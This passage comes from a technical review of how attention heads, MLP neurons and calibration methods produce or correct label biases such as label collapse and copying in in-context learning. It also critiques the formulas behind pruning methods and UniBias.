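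Dahiya and Blondin then put the mature head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. This raised the correct name's log-odds from −0.75 to +0.85 and accuracy to 68.7%. Replacing the head's output with an average lowered the log-odds by 2.66 in the fully trained model, and the drops were 1.76 and 1.59 in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. All three models still chose the correct name at least 78% of the time, so other components must help. This is good evidence that a model's preference can depend on a balance between copying and suppression, though the task contains no demonstrations.

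Heads that suppress a label do not always help the model answer correctly. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four demonstrations of a numerical rule with the labels "A" and "B". Some heads supported the correct label and others, called cancellers, opposed it. On one task in the 410-million-parameter model, masking the supporting heads lowered the correct label's margin by 0.25, and masking the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Masking both left the margin unchanged, so testing only the whole group would have missed both effects.

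Masking the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task, but the models were weak at these tasks. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%, with chance at about 50%. Wang also found that a head's role depends on the task. A group of cancellers from one of the rule tasks supported the correct answer when the model had to produce antonyms, so masking them to improve one task could harm another.

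Masking heads can also reduce an order effect. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models several examples of an arithmetic operation, one of them wrong. They looked for heads that attended unevenly to the examples and whose output changed sharply when a heavily attended example was wrong. Masking these heads moderately reduced how much the damage depended on the wrong example's position. It also improved performance in most tests, by up to a relative 11%, while masking random heads lowered it. The benefit depended on how many heads were masked. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking five had no effect, and masking eight gave the 11% gain.

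## MLP vectors and the prior preference for certain label words

MLP vectors are a more likely source of the label prior than heads that copy labels, since the vectors stay the same from prompt to prompt. The heads can't explain the prior because a prompt without demonstrations has no labels to copy.

### How one vector can favour a word

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split the effect of an MLP vector on a word into two factors. The static score is the dot product of the MLP vector and the word's output vector, which is what the logit lens computes for a single MLP vector. The dynamic coefficient is the neuron's activation, which depends on the prompt. Neuron $i$ therefore adds $c_i s_i$ to the label log-odds, where

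$$s_i = (e_{+} - e_{-}) \cdot v_i$$

and $e_{+}$ and $e_{-}$ are the output vectors of the two label words. Let $\bar c_i$ be the neuron's average activation over many queries. Then

$$c_i s_i = \bar c_i s_i + (c_i - \bar c_i)\, s_i$$

The first term is the same for every query, so it acts as a prior. The second changes with the query.

The MLP vector in the earlier film-review example added 0.4 to the log-odds per unit of activation. If its activation stays between 0.4 and 0.6, it adds 0.16 to 0.24 whatever the review. If its activation is 1 for good reviews and 0 for bad ones, it adds the same 0.2 on average but also helps to tell the reviews apart, and masking it would remove that help. The static score is the same in both cases, so the logit lens can't distinguish them.

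Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring words of randomly chosen MLP vectors. In GPT-2, the students assigned 37% of the words to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. One MLP vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". A vector that favours "positive" may therefore also favour related words.

They also showed that a constant activation can change a model's word choice across many prompts. They picked ten GPT-2 vectors that promote harmless words and set their activations to 3 on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. MLP vectors can therefore produce a preference like the label prior, but this experiment doesn't show that they normally do so.

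The logit lens is also biased toward certain words. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured a systematic error of 4 to 5 bits in the lens's predictions at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. That measurement covers the whole residual stream, but static scores could be distorted in the same way.

### The summed label logits in Llama-2-7B

Zhou and colleagues used static scores to look for the source of the label prior in Llama-2-7B, which has about 350,000 MLP vectors. For each label word, they took the vectors that rank the word among their ten highest-scoring words and added up its scores:

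$$S(\text{word}) = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{word in top ten of } v_i} e_{\text{word}} \cdot v_i$$

Zhou and colleagues compared these sums with how often the model chose each word when labelling SST-2 film reviews without demonstrations. "Positive" had a higher sum than "negative", and the model predicted it more often. The gap between "good" and "bad" was larger on both measures, but "disappointed" scored higher than "satisfied" on both. The researchers conclude that the MLP vectors cause the label prior, and they report a similar preference for option "A" in multiple-choice questions.

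The match is suggestive, but the sum leaves out the activations. The MLP layers' contribution to the prior would be $\sum_i \bar c_i s_i$ over all neurons. Zhou and colleagues in effect set the average activation to 1 for the selected vectors and 0 for the rest, so a vector whose neuron is almost never active counts as much as one that is active on every review. Activations in Llama models can also be negative, in which case a vector that normally promotes "positive" lowers that word's logit. The sum also includes only vectors that rank the word highly, so it misses those that suppress it.

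Three word pairs are also a small sample. If the sums were unrelated to the predictions, all three directions would still match by chance one time in eight. The sizes of the gaps make a coincidence less likely, but they come from the same three pairs.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that the MLP vectors are the cause. A word with a long output vector tends to get larger scores, positive or negative, from every component, including attention heads, so the output matrix could produce both the high sums and the frequent predictions. The predictions also depend on the reviews and the wording of the prompt, so they reflect more than a preference between two words.

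A direct test would be to mask the vectors in the sum and measure the label log-odds again without demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues masked some MLP vectors and raised SST-2 accuracy from 87.2% to 94.2% with one demonstration per class. However, they selected those vectors by a different rule that takes activations into account, and their prompts contained demonstrations. The result is evidence that some MLP vectors bias predictions, but it doesn't validate the sum as a measure of the label prior.

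### Neurons that track word frequency

Some MLP neurons have a simpler bias, toward common words over rare ones or the reverse. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call these token-frequency neurons. They looked for these neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, whose public training text let them count how often each token occurs.

They first built a frequency direction, a list with one number per token: the logarithm of its frequency minus the average over all tokens. They then masked each neuron by replacing its activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. In a second run they masked the neuron again but restored the part of the logits that lies along the frequency direction. If most of the change disappears, the neuron acts mainly through word frequency. The measure is

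$$1 - \frac{\text{change in error with the frequency part restored}}{\text{change in error}}$$

In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, the neurons that stood out scored about 0.6. Masking such neurons also changed how far the model's predictions were from the overall word frequencies.

Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia-410M normally moves predictions towards the overall frequencies of words. When the model was already right, masking this neuron made it more confident and reduced its error. The neuron's MLP vector favours rare words over common ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common words too often, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies. In passages that repeated an earlier passage, however, masking the neuron made the model less confident.

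Stolfo and colleagues ran these tests on web text and did not test label words. The arithmetic still limits what such neurons could do to a label. If they shift the logits by $t$ times the frequency direction, the label log-odds change by

$$t \,\log \frac{f_{+}}{f_{-}}$$

where $f_{+}$ and $f_{-}$ are the frequencies of the two label words. Two equally common words are unaffected, while one that is 2.5 times as common as the other gains $0.92\,t$, or loses that amount if $t$ is negative.

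A frequency preference can also come from outside the MLP layers. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that a bias parameter just before the output matrix makes BERT and GPT-2 more likely to predict common words. Llama models have no such parameter. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *The Direction of Ignorance*. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, they found a single direction in the residual stream that the output matrix converts into approximate word frequencies. They argue that token-frequency neurons work by writing along this direction, as any other component could.

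Liu and colleagues measure the final residual stream along this direction with a number $\lambda$. The model's prediction then has the form

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{context}) \propto f(\text{word})^{\lambda} \, L(\text{word})$$

where $L$ is the part that comes from the rest of the residual stream. For two label words, the frequency part of the log-odds is $\lambda \log (f_{+}/f_{-})$, so $\lambda$ plays the same role as $t$. It was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. It stayed high when they shuffled the words, and it jumped when they switched to another article partway through. In Llama-3.1-70B it fell below zero, which favours rarer words.

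Scaling $\lambda$ down to 65% of its value reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's errors on a set of maths problems by 14.3%. Scaling it up increased the errors, and changes of the same size in a random direction only made the model worse. The best reduction was statistically significant in only two of nine models, and none of the tests involved few-shot labels.

This mechanism seems too weak to explain most strong label priors. A gap of 3 in the log-odds often occurs when a model gives every query the same label, but at $\lambda = 1$ it would require one word to be about 20 times as common as the other. This fits Guo and Yuan's earlier finding that word frequency predicted the favoured label no better than chance. In a later test with three new word pairs, models given an empty prompt preferred the less common word in 7 of 9 cases. However, both results pool several models, so they could mask a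 preference for common words in one model and for rare words in another.

### Label collapse

Guo and Yuan define label collapse as a model giving nearly every query the same label. They tested Llama-3, Qwen3.5 and three diffusion models: LLaDA-Base, its chat-tuned version LLaDA-Instruct, and the separately trained iLLaDA. For the ten pairs of opposites, they kept the same film reviews and changed only the label words, so a good review might be labelled "fast" and a bad one "slow". Any difference in results between these pairs must then come from the words.

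Each prompt used one of four arrangements: alternating labels, all positive labels before all negative ones, blocks of up to three, or a random order. Most prompts had 4 to 30 demonstrations, and each setting had 200 queries, half from each class. Accuracy alone is a poor way to detect collapse, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random. Guo and Yuan therefore measured the label log-odds at the answer position, which they call separation.

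If the separation is far from zero and has the same sign for nearly all queries, the model has collapsed onto one label. An average separation above 3 or below −3 identified one-sided answers with 92.5% precision and 84.7% recall.

The choice of label words made a large difference to the bias. The models leaned heavily towards "circle" over "square" in 170 of 172 settings, while all five gave balanced answers with "strong" and "weak". Most pairs were in between. With eight alternating demonstrations, Llama-3 collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs for which its answers were readable, and Qwen3.5 on 7 of 20.

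The preference without demonstrations predicted the direction more reliably when it was strong. It matched in 24 of the 29 cases where the log-odds were above 1 or below -1, compared with 33 of 45 overall. Guo and Yuan also measured the preference after removing the query, leaving only the answer slot. This preference matched in 28 of 37 cases, so most of the agreement doesn't depend on the text of the reviews. Differences in how many tokens the words split into don't seem to explain it either, since collapse also occurred in new pairs chosen to have the same number of tokens.

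The evidence is correlational, as Guo and Yuan acknowledge, and it is weaker with more labels. On a news task with four classes, the collapsed label was the one the model preferred without demonstrations in 144 of 435 cases (33%), compared with 25% by chance.

### How demonstrations change the preference

A model's prior preference for one label doesn't determine how it answers when given demonstrations. Without demonstrations, iLLaDA and LLaDA-Base had similar preferences for "positive" over "negative". With four or more, iLLaDA gave balanced and mostly correct answers, while LLaDA-Base collapsed to "positive". Demonstrations can also reverse the preference. On "safe" and "unsafe", iLLaDA leaned towards "safe" without demonstrations but answered "unsafe" to every query in all 51 settings with four or more demonstrations.

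The order of the demonstrations can have the same effect. When eight demonstrations alternated between the labels "ancient" and "modern", three of the five models collapsed to "ancient". When all the "ancient" demonstrations came first, all five collapsed to "modern". The second result is consistent with recency bias, but the first is not, because the alternating prompts also ended in "modern".

With alternating prompts, answers also sometimes depended on whether the number of demonstrations was odd or even. These prompts always begin with a positive label, so an even number of demonstrations gives equal label counts and ends with a negative label, while an odd number gives one extra positive label and ends with a positive one. Where this difference affected the answers, Guo and Yuan found fewer positive answers after an odd number, the opposite of what majority and recency bias would produce.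 With ten or more demonstrations, Llama-3 answered "true" to 79–91% of queries after an even number and to 28–44% after an odd number. With "clean" and "toxic" as labels, iLLaDA answered "clean" to 18–99% of queries after an even number and to at most 5% after an odd number.

Guo and Yuan leave this pattern unexplained. A fixed preference for one word can't explain it, because the words stay the same. The model may be continuing the alternation, since the next label after "true, false, true, false" would be "true". Heads that suppress the most recent label, like those in Qwen3-4B, would have the same effect. Both explanations fit the lack of an odd-even pattern when Guo and Yuan grouped the labels, because those prompts don't alternate and always end with the negative label. Changing the earlier labels while keeping the last one fixed could help distinguish the two explanations.

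### What calibration repairs

Calibration methods differ in what they subtract from the label log-odds, so comparing them gives some evidence about what causes the collapse. Guo and Yuan tested several methods on 86 combinations of model and word pair with eight alternating demonstrations, and 45 of these combinations had collapsed. A collapsed combination counts as repaired if each label gets between 20% and 80% of the answers after calibration.

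| Method | What it subtracts | Repaired, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds for queries with no content, such as "N/A" | 16 |
| Domain-context calibration | Log-odds for random words from the task's texts | 16 |
| Pointwise mutual information | Log-odds for the same query without demonstrations | 4 |
| Batch calibration | Average log-odds over all test queries | 45 |

Pointwise mutual information, which subtracts the log-odds without demonstrations, repaired only 4 cases and none of the 38 most one-sided ones. If demonstrations left the label prior unchanged, this subtraction should have removed most of it. The prior therefore often has the right direction but the wrong size, and demonstrations must add to it or amplify it. MLP vectors could still be responsible, because demonstrations can change their activations, which a sum of static scores would miss.

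Contextual calibration can capture some of what the demonstrations add, because it keeps them in the prompt. In the 38 most one-sided cases, its success depended on how much of the average log-odds the empty queries reproduced. It repaired none of the 18 cases where they reproduced less than 55%, but four of the five where they reproduced at least 80%. The rest of the preference seems to arise only when the prompt contains a real query.

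In nine of the 45 cases, batch calibration balanced the answers without restoring accuracy. The log-odds in those cases contained no usable information about the query, so changing the decision threshold could not improve accuracy. On the three new word pairs, batch calibration balanced all 298 collapsed settings and restored accuracy in 207 of them.

On the task with four news classes, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed settings, while contextual calibration repaired only 49. An offset for each label can therefore explain most collapses in this larger task too, but queries without content rarely give a good estimate of that offset.

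### Where in the model the preference appears

Guo and Yuan applied the logit lens after every layer of Llama-3, iLLaDA and LLaDA-Base, using ten word pairs and eight demonstrations. Each model has 32 layers. In iLLaDA, as in Llama-3, the separation emerged only in the last few layers and peaked between layers 29 and 32. LLaDA-Base showed the same late rise for some pairs, including "positive" and "negative". For four other pairs, including "circle" and "square", the separation was already large before the first layer.

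No MLP layer has run at that point, so MLP vectors cannot cause this early preference. In a diffusion model, the answer position initially contains only a placeholder token, which is the same in every prompt. The preference must come from how the placeholder's embedding aligns with the output vectors of the two label words. That embedding remains part of the residual stream, but its share of the final log-odds may be small once the layers have added their outputs.

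MLP vectors could contribute to the late rise, but the last layers also contain attention heads, and both can use information from earlier layers. Guo and Yuan did not mask either component or measure their separate contributions. Their results locate the preference in certain layers and at the output matrix, not in individual MLP vectors. Identifying the vectors would require masking neurons in those late layers and checking whether the separation moves towards zero, with and without demonstrations.

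## MLP neurons that favour copying an answer from the examples

An MLP neuron's vector is the same in every prompt, so the neuron can't copy whatever word a given prompt contains, as an attention head can. But its output could make later components copy more. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) searched for such neurons, which they call copying neurons, and removed them. They published a much fuller version under the same title in 2026.

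They define a copying error as a wrong answer that matches one of the demonstrated answers. If $S$ is the set of demonstrated answers, $y^*$ the correct answer and $y$ the model's answer, an error counts as copying when

$$y \neq y^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad y \in S$$

### Scoring and removing neurons

To collect copying errors, Ali and colleagues had models count the vowels in a word:

```
Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →
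```

The correct answer is 3, so "2" and "5" are copying errors and "4" is an ordinary mistake. The dataset has 400 prompts like this, with counts from 1 to 8, split into 300 for scoring neurons and 100 for validation. The two demonstrations always have different counts, and neither is correct for the query, so copying is always wrong, unlike in most classification prompts.

In nine models given two demonstrations, 38% to 78% of errors were copying errors. A model that picked uniformly at random among the seven wrong counts would match a demonstrated answer 29% of the time. The models seem to copy more often than chance, although the comparison is rough because some vowel counts are much more common than others.

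For each prompt with a copying error, the method measures how much each neuron contributes to the gap between the demonstrated answers and the correct one:

$$F = |P(y_1) - P(y^*)| + |P(y_2) - P(y^*)|$$

It does this with integrated gradients, a standard way to attribute a model's output to its parts. An ordinary gradient measures how $F$ responds to a tiny change in a neuron. This can be close to zero even for an important neuron, because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves. Integrated gradients instead turns the neuron up from zero to its normal value $w_j$ and averages the gradients along the way, here in 20 steps:

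$$\text{IG}_j \approx \frac{w_j}{20} \sum_{r=1}^{20} \left. \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_j} \right|_{\frac{r}{20} w_j}$$

If everything else stays fixed, the result approximates the effect of masking that neuron, which is $F$ with the neuron minus $F$ without it. Gradients are convenient because one backward pass gives them for many neurons at once.

The method then rescales each neuron's scores to lie between 0 and 1, averages them over the prompts and ranks the neurons. It removes the top 1 to 10% in a single layer by setting their weights to zero. To choose the layer and the percentage, Ali and colleagues tried every combination, 240 for the 24-layer OPT-350M, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the validation prompts. They then used the same pruned model for all other tasks.

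In GPT2-Small, the search selected 5% of the neurons in the first layer, or about 154 of 3,072. It selected the first layer in five of the ten models whose settings the paper lists, and never a layer in the last third of a model. This is consistent with an indirect effect, since such early neurons are unlikely to produce the answer directly. But first-layer neurons process every token of the prompt before later layers do, so removing them could help for reasons unrelated to copying.

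### Results across tasks and architectures

Ali and colleagues tested the pruned models on 18 tasks that played no part in choosing the neurons. Seven involve letters, numbers or lists, five involve word forms or antonyms, and six involve facts such as capitals. Most of the models belong to GPT-2 or to OPT and BLOOM, two open model families from 2022. They also tested Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Averaged over the 18 tasks, their results come to:

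| Model | One demonstration, original | One demonstration, pruned | Four demonstrations, original | Four demonstrations, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 27.1% | 35.1% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| GPT2-Medium | 39.8% | 46.2% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| OPT-125M | 14.8% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| OPT-2.7B | 39.2% | 44.1% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| BLOOM-560M | 36.2% | 42.3% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 42.9% | 46.8% | 66.9% | 69.5% |
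| Mamba-130M | 31.4% | 41.0% | 60.4% | 62.9% |

The gains are smaller with four demonstrations than with one, and smaller in the larger model of each family. With up to 64 demonstrations they shrink further. Llama-3-8B, one of the largest models tested, went from 68% to 73% on word-form tasks with one demonstration and from 89% to 90% with four. The gains may shrink partly because there is less room for improvement.

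The effect of pruning also varies a lot by task. With one demonstration, it raised GPT2-Small's average by 12 percentage points on the letter and list tasks, 10 on the word tasks and 2 on the factual ones. Some individual gains were much larger. With two demonstrations, OPT-1.3B's accuracy at turning capital letters into lowercase rose from 24% to 83%. In the first version of the paper, Ali and colleagues report that Mamba-130M went from 9% to 73% at the reverse task with one demonstration. Mamba has no separate MLP layers, so they pruned units in the projection at the start of a layer instead. This result extends the method to another architecture, but it isn't evidence about MLP neurons.

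Side effects were mostly small. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-8B's scores changed by at most 0.3 points. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by less than 2% in most models but by 12% in Llama-3-8B.

The pruned models could still copy when a task required it. Llama-3.1 retrieved facts from long texts with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 98.4% before pruning, and Llama-7B improved from 87% to 91% on a test of exact copying. Ali and colleagues suggest that the removed neurons trigger copying as a shortcut when the model is uncertain, but that the ability to copy depends on other parts of the model.

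### What the ablations show

To test the ingredients of the method, Ali and colleagues changed one at a time. These are the results with one demonstration:

| Model and task | Original | Full method | Attributing only the top answer's probability | No rescaling of scores | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, uppercase | 24% | 51% | 30% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT2-Small, uppercase | 24% | 53% | 37% | 45% | 34% |
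| BLOOM-560M, uppercase | 76% | 81% | 77% | 78% | 76% |
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 20% | 29% | 18% | 22% | 20% |
| GPT2-Small, antonyms | 6% | 19% | 17% | 15% | 8% |

(The paper also gives antonym results for BLOOM-560M, but they match its figures for BLOOM-1.1B elsewhere, so they probably belong to the larger model.)

In OPT-350M, removing random neurons produced no gain, so the ranking clearly contains useful information. The evidence is weaker in GPT2-Small, where random pruning produced about a third of the full gain on the uppercase task. Ali and colleagues consider it essential to attribute the gap between copied and correct answers rather than the probability of the top answer. That holds for OPT-350M, but in GPT2-Small, attributing the top answer's probability worked nearly as well on antonyms, and equally well with two demonstrations.

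They also checked whether the benefit comes from adapting the model to the vowel task. Fine-tuning on vowel counting left GPT2-Small's accuracy on word-form tasks at 31% with two demonstrations, while pruning raised it to 44%. Choosing which neurons to prune using antonyms or people's languages instead of vowels also helped, though usually less.

### Problems with the score

The absolute value in $F$ makes it hard to tell neurons that promote copying from neurons that oppose it. Suppose that in the "Octopus" prompt, "5" has probability 0.4, the correct "3" has 0.3, and a neuron lowers the probability of "2" from 0.2 to 0.1 without changing the others. The neuron suppresses a copied answer, so its score should be negative. But the distance between "2" and "3" grows from 0.1 to 0.2, so its score is +0.1, as if it had promoted copying.

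Some neurons seem to inhibit copying from the prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports this effect for entropy neurons, which mainly adjust how confident a prediction is, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Masking them changed whether a model relied on its prompt or on what it had learned in training.

The rescaling causes a similar problem. The published formula subtracts each neuron's lowest score over all prompts and divides by the range of its scores. A neuron with scores of −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 suppresses copying on every prompt, but its rescaled scores are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. A neuron with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 always promotes copying, but its rescaled scores average only 0.33. If the code follows the formula, the ranking reflects neither the sign nor the size of a neuron's effect. That would make the large accuracy gain from rescaling in the ablation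 hard to explain. The validation step may compensate, because it keeps only a combination that produces more correct answers.

The correct count never appears among the demonstrated answers in the validation prompts, which biases the validation towards any change that makes a model avoid those answers. Classification prompts differ because their examples usually include the correct label.

### Sentiment labels and object counting

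Ali and colleagues also tested Llama-2 on film reviews from SST-2 and SST-5, which has five levels of sentiment, and Llama-3-8B on counting the objects in a sentence. The pruned models did better than the originals and better than two methods that don't change the model's neurons, one that weights the demonstrations and one that searches for a better instruction.

On object counting, copying accounted for 10% of Llama-3-8B's errors with one demonstration and 24% with four. Pruning lowered these shares to 4% and 15%. Even before pruning, most of the model's errors on this task had other causes.

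The sentiment results are hard to interpret because the definition of a copying error doesn't distinguish copying from ordinary misclassification. If a prompt contains both "positive" and "negative", every wrong label matches a demonstrated one. A model that misclassifies a sarcastic review is then counted as making a copying error, even if the demonstrations had no effect on its prediction. The same happens on SST-5 whenever the wrong label is among those shown. The definition works much better for capitals or plurals, where a demonstrated answer is almost never right for another query.

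Ali and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B equal numbers of positive and negative demonstrations to rule out label imbalance as the cause of the gains. Pruning raised accuracy from 88.1% to 89.8% with two demonstrations, but only from 92.0% to 92.2% with four and from 92.4% to 92.6% with six. If they used the standard SST-2 test set of 872 sentences, a gain of 0.2 points means about two more sentences classified correctly. Balanced labels exclude majority label bias, but the gain could still come from a weaker recency bias or a change in the label prior. Reporting how often the model predicted each label would have helped separate these explanations.

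The method was also not designed to find majority or recency bias. The vowel prompts show each answer once, and $F$ treats the first and last answers alike. A neuron that makes the model copy all demonstrated answers equally would score highly, but its effects on the two labels would cancel in a balanced classification prompt.

### Task vectors and induction heads

To test whether pruning also helps models recognise the task, Ali and colleagues inserted task vectors into prompts without demonstrations. Task vectors resemble the function vectors discussed earlier but consist of the whole residual stream at the last position after some layer. The researchers tested OPT-2.7B and BLOOM-560M on plurals and capitals, and GPT2-Small and BLOOM-1.1B on antonyms and on naming the next letter of the alphabet. Task vectors from the pruned models gave higher accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence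 that the removed neurons had interfered with recognising the task.

This is some of the paper's most interesting evidence, because the prompt that receives the vector contains no demonstrated answers to copy. The improvement must therefore come from the vector itself or from the pruned model's ability to use it. Inserting the pruned model's vectors into the original model would distinguish these two explanations. In either case, pruning seems to do more than block a copied answer at the end.

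After pruning, the average contribution of the top 2% of induction heads, measured with integrated gradients, rose from 0.121 to 0.129 in Llama-2 and from 0.162 to 0.171 in Llama-3. These increases are small, and the heads with the lowest induction scores contributed nearly as much, at 0.110 in Llama-2 and 0.145 in Llama-3. Still, the results give no sign that pruning works by weakening the heads that copy.

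### Later work on pruning and copying

No independent replication seems to have appeared. The closest successor is *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025), by three of the same researchers and a new co-author. They applied almost the same method to newer models, using prompts without demonstrations. They attributed the logit of the model's top answer to individual neurons, much like the version that had done worse in the earlier ablation. They then removed between 5 and 40% of one layer's neurons, using ten examples from the task itself to choose the neurons, the layer and the percentage.

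The gains were at least as large as before. SST-2 accuracy rose from 88.6% to 93.5% in the chat version of Llama-2-7B and from 88.9% to 92.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 42.5% to 52.9% on SST-5. Random pruning barely changed accuracy, often leaving even the second decimal the same, which is surprising if it removed as many neurons.

These prompts named the possible labels but contained no example answers to copy. Pruning influential neurons can therefore improve sentiment classification even when there is no copying from demonstrations to reduce, which makes copying a less convincing explanation for the earlier SST-2 gains. Ali, Katz and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing shortcuts learned from other kinds of data. Some of the neurons may instead favour one label regardless of the input, since a neuron that favours "positive" on every review would contribute strongly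 to many top answers. Ali, Katz and colleagues don't report how the balance of predicted labels changed.

Neurons linked to repetition can also be useful. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that become more active once a text starts repeating itself. They then showed the model ten labelled strings, some patterned, such as "XHXH", and others random, such as "ZEWF", with "Foo" and "Bar" as the labels. Masking up to 250 of these neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered the share of patterned strings the model labelled correctly by up to 60%. Masking those in the early or middle layers did little harm.

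Doan and colleagues conclude that the late neurons help the model recognise patterns, but the model also became better at labelling the random strings. With only two labels, a general shift from answering "Foo" to answering "Bar" would produce both changes, even if the model recognised patterns as well as before.

Removing a tendency to copy is also not enough when the model can't produce the right answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which copying and following the rule always give different answers. A prompt might define the endings "or" for big, "il" for small, "um" for one and "nak" for many. The model then sees made-up words for three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and has to produce the word for many big wugs. Following the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings from the closest example gives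 "wug-or-um".

Six of 17 models strongly preferred the copied answer and eight strongly preferred the correct one. Size alone doesn't explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied and Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. Yang and colleagues then trained SmolLM2-360M with a penalty that almost eliminated ten copying heads' attention to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Training the larger SmolLM2-1.7B on text in which 3% of documents contained similar exercises brought it close to perfect accuracy.

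They penalised heads rather than neurons, so this doesn't directly contradict the pruning results, but it does suggest why those results vary so much between tasks. Suppressing the copied answer may be enough if the model can already do the task, such as capitalising a letter, but the same pruning helps little if the model hasn't learned the required fact, such as a country's capital.

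## Finding and masking biased heads and MLP vectors together

The fixes described so far each act on one kind of component. Yu and Ananiadou adjust attention heads, and Ali and colleagues remove neurons. Zhou and colleagues' method, UniBias, finds and masks both biased attention heads and biased MLP vectors. It targets any steady preference for a label, whether it comes from the label prior, the label counts or the order of the demonstrations. It requires no training, but it does require access to the model's internals and a few dozen examples of the task.

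### What counts as a biased component

The search keeps the demonstrations fixed and changes only the query. Zhou and colleagues call a component biased if its output relates to the labels, favours some labels over others, and barely varies across queries. The third criterion matters most, because a head that raises "Positive" for good reviews and "Negative" for bad ones is useful no matter how strong the effect is.

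For an MLP vector $v$, let $g_j = e_j \cdot v$ be its static score for label $j$, where $e_j$ is the output vector of the label's first token. Let $\bar g$ be the average over the $C$ labels, and let $\mu(c)$ and $\sigma(c)$ be the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation over the queries. The three conditions, as the paper prints them, amount to

$$\sum_j g_j > t_1, \qquad \frac{1}{C}\sum_j (g_j - \bar g) > t_2, \qquad \frac{\sigma(c)}{\mu(c)} < t_3$$

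Only the last one depends on the queries.

A head's output does change with the query, so Zhou and colleagues apply the logit lens to its output at the last position for every query. They average the first two scores over the queries. For the third, they take the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each label's logit and compute a weighted sum:

$$\sum_j w_j \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j} < t_3', \qquad w_j = \frac{\mu_j}{\sum_i \mu_i}$$

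The bias formula can't work as printed, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. If the label logits are 3 and 1, for example, their average is 2 and the deviations are +1 and −1. Every component would score zero, so a positive threshold would reject all of them and a negative one would accept all of them. The paper describes the score as the distance between each label's logit and the overall average, which suggests that the experiments used absolute or squared deviations. With absolute deviations and two labels, the score is half the size of the label log-odds, which is a sensible measure of bias.

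The variation formula for heads has a subtler problem. The weights cancel the individual means, which leaves

$$\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j}{\sum_j \mu_j}$$

The denominator is the total the head adds to all the label words, which does not affect the label log-odds. A head that raises every label word a lot can therefore look constant even when its preference between labels depends heavily on the query.

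The following invented heads illustrate this, with thresholds of 1 for the sum, 0.1 for the mean absolute deviation and 0.1 for the variation ratio.

| Head | Average logits (Positive, Negative) | Standard deviation of each | Sum | Mean absolute deviation | Variation ratio | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the last label | 1.0, 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Reads the review | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.44 | No |
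| Reads the review and raises both labels | 5.2, 4.8 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Suppresses "Positive" | −1.0, −0.2 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.17 | No |

The first two results are desirable. The third head, however, might give the two labels 5.5 and 4.5 for good reviews and 4.9 and 5.1 for bad ones. Its log-odds are then +1.0 and −0.2, so it distinguishes the reviews correctly, and masking it would remove that information. Dividing the standard deviation of the log-odds by their mean would give 1.5, and the head would not be masked.

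The fourth head favours "Negative" by 0.8 on every query, which is the kind of bias UniBias is meant to remove. UniBias misses it because the head lowers the scores of both label words, and the relatedness criterion only accepts components that raise those scores as a group.

Negative values also cause problems for MLP vectors. If a neuron's average activation is negative, so is $\sigma(c)/\mu(c)$, and the neuron passes any positive threshold, however much its activation varies. Its static scores also have the wrong sign. Taking an absolute value in the code would fix the threshold problem but not the sign of the scores.

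### Choosing the thresholds by balance

Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds with a grid search. They take a support set of 20 examples per class, try every combination of thresholds, mask the components that each combination selects and average the model's label logits over the support set. They keep the combination with the most balanced average:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_t \; \text{Bias}(P(t))$$

Here $P(t)$ contains the average label logits under thresholds $t$. (Bias is the same function as before, so it also needs absolute or squared deviations here. Otherwise every combination would tie.)

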